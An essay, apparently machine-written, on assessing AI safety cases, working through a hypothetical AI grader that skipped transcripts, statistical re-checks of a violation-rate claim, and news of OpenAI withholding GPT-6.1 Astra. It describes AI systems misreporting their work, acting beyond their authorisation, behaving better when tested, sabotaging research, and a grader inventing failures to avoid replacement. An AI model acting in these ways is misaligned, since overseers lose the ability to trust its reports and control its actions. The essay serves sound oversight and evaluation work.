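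- The readers catch every violation and report none that did not happen. If they catch only 90%, they need to read about 3,330 transcripts. A second person should check anything they flag, since a few false alarms could refute C1 by mistake.
- The developer fixes the size of the sample in advance.

Well-meaning readers can easily break the last of these. Suppose they find one violation, read another 1,747 transcripts, find nothing more, and stop. One violation in 4,742 transcripts would have been good enough if they had planned to read that many from the start. But giving Model B a second chance after a bad result raises a system at the limit's chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

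A good system can also fail the test with the smallest sample. If Model B's true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no violations in 2,995 tasks. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. If people read all 10,000 transcripts, the test can allow up to four violations and still support C1, and the chances of passing rise to 44% and over 99%. A developer that believes Model B is well within the limit therefore has a reason to pay for the full reading, which would take about 1,700 hours.

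### Repeating the work with another source

A repeat requires new runs of Model B as well as new grades, so it takes most of the work of the original test. Repeating the test is the natural choice when the raw data are suspect, which is why the FDA asked drug makers to repeat the studies Synapse had done.

Outsiders cannot always repeat an AI developer's work. OpenAI has not released the model that wrote its October manuscripts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat claims that a single agent solved the problems from one prompt as unverified until people can replicate the results. Anyone can check the formal theorems by running the Lean files, but people need the model to check the claim about how it found them.

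A replacement AI with similar training may repeat the original error because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, such models tend to share blind spots. Suppose the developer regrades the transcripts with Model A2, which learned from the same reward function as Model A. If that function gave full marks for a quick pass, A2 may skip transcripts too, and its 10,000 new clean grades would be as worthless as the old ones. A model from another company is a safer choice, though it may still have learned from much of the same text. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people are not perfectly independent either, because human researchers share biases.

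Once the developer has discarded Model A's grades, A2 only has to be accurate enough for the task and free of the fault that discredited Model A. It no longer has to be independent of Model A in other respects. The developer should not test this by checking how often A2 agrees with Model A, because two graders that both skip transcripts will agree almost perfectly.

The developer would do better to mix transcripts that contain known violations into the ordinary ones. If A2 catches all of 59 randomly chosen examples, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of violations like those, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Establishing a 99% catch rate with the same confidence would take 299 examples. However, violations that engineers invent may be easier to spot than the ones Model B commits. To test whether A2 skips parts of a transcript, the developer can put a random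 code somewhere in each one and require A2 to report it. This would show that A2 had reached that part of the file, but not that it had understood it.

In most sciences, later work would eventually expose a flawed replication. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety research cannot depend on this, because a developer might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. The developer therefore needs to test the replacement source before using its results.

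### Why a clean audit is worth less than a repeat

A developer may prefer to have auditors check Model A's other work for signs of trouble and keep the work if they find none, since this usually takes less effort than redoing it. But Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors distinguished sabotaged from sound research little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

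Suppose another team's safety case relies on other grades that Model A produced. The team's assessor thinks it equally likely that Model A was a sound grader and that it passed everything. If she starts with the same confidence as for C1 (0.60) and uses the same figures for a sound grader, her confidence in the team's claim is 0.73.

Suppose auditors pass 70% of sound work and 50% of bad work. These invented figures correspond to an AUROC of 0.60. A clean audit then raises the probability that Model A graded properly from 50% to 58%, and her confidence in the claim from 0.73 to 0.75. If a sound grader redid the work and reported "safe", her confidence would be 0.93 without using Model A's grades.

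The audit adds so little because it is evidence about Model A's work, and supports the claim only by making Model A's report more believable. Repeating the work provides direct evidence about the claim.

The study examined deliberate sabotage, and carelessness can be much easier to find. For example, an engineer with the grading logs can see whether Model A opened a file. An audit that finds a fault can also be valuable, because others can confirm the fault. OpenAI says an internal audit found the errors in its October manuscripts, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Once someone has pointed out a wrong sign, other mathematicians can check it.

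### Replacing the argument

If the developer cannot restore C1 with reasonable effort, it can argue for T in another way. If claim D (that no change reaches the live systems until a person has approved it) is enough to support T, the developer can drop C1 from the argument. C1 is still unsupported, so nobody should keep quoting the 0.1% figure.

The burden falls mostly on the people who use Model B. If it proposes 200 changes a day and each takes a minute to review, somebody spends over three hours a day on approvals. The assessor also has to trust those people to notice a bad change as reliably late in the afternoon as early in the morning.

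A less drastic option is to narrow the claim. If the software cut off only long transcripts, the developer might keep C1 for short tasks and restrict Model B to those. The developer would have to enforce the restriction, because the narrower claim doesn't cover the long tasks that customers might still give the model.

The developer risks looking for whatever argument leads back to the conclusion it already had. Diemert and colleagues recall the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a matter of paperwork. A developer that has believed C1 for months could easily treat the loss of Model A's grades as just a gap in the paperwork.

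If the developer stated in the original case what each combination of evidence would establish, the assessor can hold the new argument to that standard.

### When to trust the original source again

Restoring C1 does not restore trust in Model A, because a grader that passes every transcript will nearly always be right when violations are rare. If readers find no violations in 2,995 transcripts, Model A was right to pass all of them, including the ones it never opened.

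The assessor should accept new work from Model A only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The developer knows why Model A skipped the transcripts and has removed the cause.
2. Model A has passed a test on the same kind of work, with known violations among ordinary transcripts and with results that somebody else scored.
3. A named person has accepted responsibility for relying on it.
4. People continue to check a random sample of its work, under a rule fixed in advance for when to suspend it again.

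How hard it is to meet them depends on the cause. If the software cut off long transcripts, Model A may not have been at fault, and the developer can repair the software and test it on long files within days. If Model A learned that a quick read scores well, the developer has to change the training and then treat the retrained model as a new grader. If Model A was trying to get Model B deployed, a good test result is much weaker evidence, because a model with that aim would have good reason to grade carefully whenever it suspected a test. The developer should then use Model A only where a sound check would catch a false result, as with the proof for C3, and using another model may be simpler.

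A named person is required because, as Dykstra points out, a colleague who approves a change can face questions and sanctions, whereas an AI agent's approval leaves nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged otherwise. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from an advisory group of mathematicians, describes a corresponding norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. But people can now get arguments from an AI that they can't understand or verify. An engineer who signs for Model A's grades doesn't need to have read every transcript, but should know how often the model misses violations and which kinds of task it hasn't been tested on.

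Trust also has to end when the conditions behind it change. A new version of Model A, longer transcripts or a different list of prohibited actions would be a reason to repeat the test. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which here would be roughly the time between such a change and the moment people stop relying on the old result.

None of this applies to Model A's work from before the repair. A test of the repaired model is no evidence that the earlier version read the transcripts it graded, so the old grades remain excluded from the safety case.

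## What assessors must do when the claim is shown to be false

Regrading can also weaken the developer's case. Suppose people read all 10,000 transcripts and find prohibited actions in 40 of them. Model B's rate then appears to be about 0.4%, while C1 says it is under 0.1%. Assessors now have plenty of evidence against C1, rather than just a lack of evidence for it.

Clean transcripts would not make the 40 go away. Model B would have to do another 30,000 tasks without a violation before the observed rate even fell to 0.1%, and a system that breaks the rules in 0.4% of tasks has essentially no chance of doing that. Under the approach in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, the developer must change the case, and possibly the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual risk. For Model B, there are four options:

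- **Change the system**, by retraining Model B or adding a monitor that blocks prohibited actions as they happen.
- **Change its permitted use**, for example by no longer letting it send email.
- **Change the claim.** The same 40 violations are good evidence that the rate is under 0.6%.
- **Accept the risk openly**, with a written argument that it is small.

The last two take little work, so developers will be tempted by them. But T depends on C1, and the developer presumably had a reason for choosing 0.1%. In an office that gives Model B 200 tasks a day, a rate of 0.4% means about four prohibited actions in a five-day week, compared with one under the old limit. The developer would have to show that T still follows from the weaker claim.

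The size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose that in 36 of the transcripts Model B saved a file in the wrong shared folder, and in the other four it sent a document to someone outside the company. The developer might accept the 36 and claim only that Model B takes *serious* prohibited actions in under 0.1% of tasks. Four in 10,000 is few enough to support that claim at 95% confidence. But the developer would be defining "serious" after learning which violations it needs to exclude, so an assessor should have someone who has not seen the results write the definition.

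### Checking the counter-evidence

Before anyone retrains Model B, the assessor has to check the counter-evidence. It refutes C1 only if the readers used the current list of prohibited actions, this version of Model B produced the transcripts, and the task instructions didn't authorise the actions that the readers objected to. A second reader should review the 40 transcripts mixed with 40 clean ones, without knowing which are which, so that the second reader can't simply agree with the first.

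The number of violations that survive this check determines the status of C1.

| Violations left | Status of C1 |
|---|---|
| 16 to 40 | Refuted at the 5% level |
| 5 to 15 | Unsupported |
| 0 to 4 | Supported at 95% confidence, if the readers missed nothing |

A system exactly at C1's limit should produce about ten violations in 10,000 tasks, and the chance of 16 or more is just under 5%. C1 would therefore still be false if the second reader rejected 24 of the 40 reported violations. If he rejected 36 or more, C1 would have support, but readers who raise that many false alarms may also miss real violations. The assessor should test those readers on transcripts with known violations before she relies on the transcripts they passed.

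A developer that disputes the finding has to say what is wrong with it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby warn against answering a challenge by merely denying it, because "it is false that C1 is false" just restates C1. An objection should target something the counter-evidence depends on, such as the list the readers used.

A reply to a challenge also has to address everything that could sustain it. In the example of a newly installed light, someone objects that the bulb, the switch or the wiring may soon fail. Proving that the bulb is long-lasting addresses only one of these three concerns, and the claim that the light is in order stays unsupported until someone has dealt with the switch and the wiring.

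### What a claim returns to

Suppose the check finds that the readers used an obsolete list of prohibited actions and did not record which action they objected to in each transcript. Nobody can correct their count, so the reading is worthless as evidence about C1. C1 is no longer refuted, and the developer may want to announce that Model B is vindicated.

That would be wrong, because defeating the counter-evidence does not restore C1's original support. That support was Model A's grades, which the assessor has already thrown out, so C1 is unsupported again. In the earlier calculation, her confidence in C1 was 0.60 before any grading and 0.93 while she trusted Model A. The report of 40 violations brought it close to zero, and without that report it returns to 0.60.

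The result would be different for C2, the claim that the access controls block prohibited actions. Suppose an outside tester reports that he got past the controls, but then turns out to have used an administrator's account, which the controls are supposed to let through. His report is no longer a reason to think C2 false. The original testers' results are still on file and haven't been discredited, so they support C2 again.

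When a claim's refutation is itself defeated, the assessor has to work out the claim's status again from the evidence that remains, not copy the old status back from the file. If months passed between the refutation and its defeat, other evidence for the claim may have been discredited in the meantime, and nobody would have had much reason to update the file while everyone thought the claim was false.

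### Restricting use and repairing the system

If companies already use Model B, the assessor should not wait for the check to finish before she restricts it. Under the earlier rule for weighing harms, an assessor who thought there was a 40% chance that Model B was unsafe could leave it in use if an accident would be less than 1.5 times as harmful as a needless stop. If a credible report of 40 violations raises that chance to 80%, she can leave it in use only if an accident would be less than a quarter as harmful as a needless stop. An unconfirmed adverse report can therefore justify a restriction, which she can lift if the report turns out to be wrong.

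Unlike a lack of evidence, a refutation usually shows where the danger is. If 31 of the 40 violations involved email, the developer can switch off email first, which would remove most of the known harm while engineers look for the cause. This would not restore C1, because the other nine violations are still too many to support it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI says it then paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks before continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. The length of each pause seems to have depended on how much harm the work could do.

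Engineers need to know the cause before they can choose a repair. If the instructions in some tasks were ambiguous, rewriting them may be enough. If Model B learned in training to prioritize finishing a task over staying within its permissions, it needs different training. If the engineers train it to avoid the 40 recorded violations without knowing why they happened, it may learn to avoid violations only in those 40 situations.

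Adding a monitor may be quicker than retraining, though Model A should not be the monitor. If the monitor stopped 90% of Model B's prohibited actions, the rate of completed ones would fall from 0.4% to 0.04%. The claim would then be about Model B and the monitor together, and the 90% figure would need its own evidence.

The repaired system needs a new argument. C3 carries over if nobody has altered the permission checker. C2 probably does too, though someone should check whether retraining has made Model B better at getting around the controls. C1 needs entirely new evidence, because the 10,000 transcripts come from a model the developer has replaced. The new test must use different tasks, since Model B may have been trained on the old ones.

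The assessor should also ask how many repaired versions the developer has tested. A system exactly at C1's limit has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 clean transcripts. If the developer tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the developer reports only the version that passed, the assessor can't account for this higher chance.

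The refutation should stay in the file. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby let developers mark a confirmed defeater as "addressed" and keep it as a comment that describes the problem and how they solved it. The comment may become hard to follow once the case around it has changed, so the developer can instead rewrite it as a challenge that the new case answers. Either way, an engineer who later wants to remove the monitor can find out why it is there.

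### When a discredited AI reports a failure

Suppose that Model A, after the assessor has discarded its grades, reports violations in 40 transcripts. The report alone cannot refute C1, but it identifies the transcripts, and a person can read all 40 in about seven hours. If the reader finds a prohibited action in each, that reading refutes C1 regardless of Model A's reliability. It also doesn't matter that Model A chose which transcripts to read, because 40 violations in 10,000 tasks are already more than C1 allows, and any violations in the other transcripts would only add to the total.

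If the reader finds nothing, C1 is no better supported than before, since 9,960 transcripts are still unread.

Checking is harder if Model A also ran the tasks and wrote the transcripts, because someone has to repeat the tasks and see whether Model B fails again. AI agents do not behave identically every time, so a single clean run is weak evidence that Model B does not fail. If Model B takes the prohibited action in 20% of attempts at a task, there is a 33% chance that five repeats will all be clean. Assessors would need 14 repeats to bring that chance below 5%.

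Ignoring the report could easily lead to more work than checking it. If cleaning up after a real fault would take 10,000 hours, even a 1% chance that the report is right justifies up to 100 hours of checking.

One argument for treating a discredited source's unfavourable reports differently from its favourable ones is that the unfavourable reports are easier to check. A report of a violation refers to a particular transcript, whereas a report of no violations covers all of them.

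Another argument depends on what is wrong with the source. In the earlier calculations, a "safe" verdict from the sound grader multiplies the odds of C1 by 9.5, and an "unsafe" verdict divides them by 18 (0.90 / 0.05). The table gives the corresponding figures if there is a 20% chance that Model A has a particular fault and an 80% chance that it is sound.

| Suspected fault | "Safe" multiplies the odds of C1 by | "Unsafe" divides the odds of C1 by |
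|---|---|---|
| It passes everything | 3.4 | 18 |
| It flips a coin | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| It fails everything | 9.5 | 3.8 |

Suspecting that Model A passes everything, which is close to its actual fault, does not weaken an "unsafe" report from it, because a grader that passes everything would never produce one. If the suspicion is that Model A grades by coin flip, both its "safe" and "unsafe" reports lose weight. If the suspicion is that it fails everything, only its "unsafe" reports do.

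The last row matters because an AI could have a reason to invent failures. Model A might do so to keep Model B from replacing it, and Lynch and colleagues' simulated agents mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. False alarms also waste reviewers' time. If Model A flagged 3,000 transcripts, people would need 500 hours to read them. They could read a random 59 instead, but even if those had no violations, the rest could plausibly contain more than a hundred.

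This policy is also objectionable in principle, because an assessor who rejects Model A's "safe" reports as unreliable but accepts its "unsafe" reports out of caution is choosing evidence by its conclusion. Any source that makes random errors will eventually report a failure, even for a safe system, so no system could pass, and developers would learn not to ask such sources for evidence.

Ignoring all of Model A's reports would be even-handed, but it would give the developer an easy way to discard unfavorable evidence. A company could wait until the grades turned bad before looking for faults in the grader. The assessor should therefore find out whether the developer began to doubt Model A before or after the model reported the violations.

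The objection is right that the reports establish nothing in either direction until someone has checked them. But that doesn't mean the assessor should spend the same effort on favourable and unfavourable reports. She has good reason to check unfavourable ones first, because checking them usually takes less effort and a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm. If too many of Model A's unfavourable reports turn out to be false alarms when checked, she has reason to give new ones a lower priority.

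### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model improved on earlier ones in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" in two. It did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation or communicate well enough to users about the work it had done.

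Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* relays more detail from *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story. According to the newspaper, the model would carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says Jain told the newspaper that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify. The coverage also gives no scores and does not define the bar. Outsiders therefore know that the evidence was unfavorable, but can't judge how strong it was.

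Even so, OpenAI based this decision on adverse evidence and did not claim that its tests were inconclusive. It judged the claim that GPT-6.1 Astra met its standard to be false, and this judgement is more believable because OpenAI had a commercial reason to reach the opposite conclusion. The finding about dishonest reports also undercuts other evidence, because any test that relied on the model's description of its own actions would lose its value.

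OpenAI's plan resembled the repair of Model B. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. Digital Trends adds that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, and that Jain found it hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. The training that made the model more persistent may also have made it worse at stopping, though OpenAI has not said so.

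On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed training its most capable systems after a separate pause, this time without internet access. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to release.

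The new model did not fully solve the reporting problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI disclosed this weakness and released the models anyway, so it must have considered the risk acceptable. Because the finding compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much better they are than GPT-6.1 Astra.

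Comparing each model with the last is a poor standard in any case. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models, so a successor could match GPT-6 Astra and still be worse than those earlier models. A fixed limit such as C1's 0.1% prevents this drift.

The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when tested, passing a test is weaker evidence of safety, but a failure keeps most of its value as evidence unless the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing real was at stake. The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may therefore be better evidence than the ones its successor passed.

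OpenAI did not stop all releases. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged particular delays but no general halt. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. The remarks AFP quotes do not show whether OpenAI's employees could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. An assessor would need to know, because withholding a model from customers does not reduce the harm it could do inside the company.

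### Repeating the study, or blaming the evidence

A developer may respond to the 40 violations by running the test again. Repeating the tasks in which the violations occurred, for instance, is a reasonable way to check the counter-evidence. But it is an error to rerun the test in order to replace the old result, as Raptim did with its repeated measurements.

Suppose the repeat consists of 2,995 new tasks and the readers find no violations. If Model B's true rate were 0.4%, the chance of this would be about 1 in 160,000, so something other than chance must explain the difference between the two results. The new tasks may have been easier, the readers may have been less careful, or Model B may have recognised the test. Until the developer finds out which, the assessor should not pool the two results or prefer the later one. If she did pool them, the observed rate would still be 0.31%, three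 times the limit.

The other error is to describe a refutation as a problem with the evidence. This is easy to do when one investigation finds both that the evidence is unreliable and that the claim is false, for example if the people who regraded Model A's skipped transcripts also found the 40 violations. The developer could then truthfully announce that its grader had been unreliable and that it was collecting new evidence for C1. Customers would conclude that nobody knew whether Model B broke the rules too often, when the developer knew that it did. Engineers would look for a better grader instead of fixing Model B.

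Vague wording can have a similar effect without any intent to mislead. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it delays until it has had enough time to meet its own safety requirements. Someone who read only this could think the company just hadn't finished its tests. Jain's statement in September was clearer because it named the two ways the model had fallen short.
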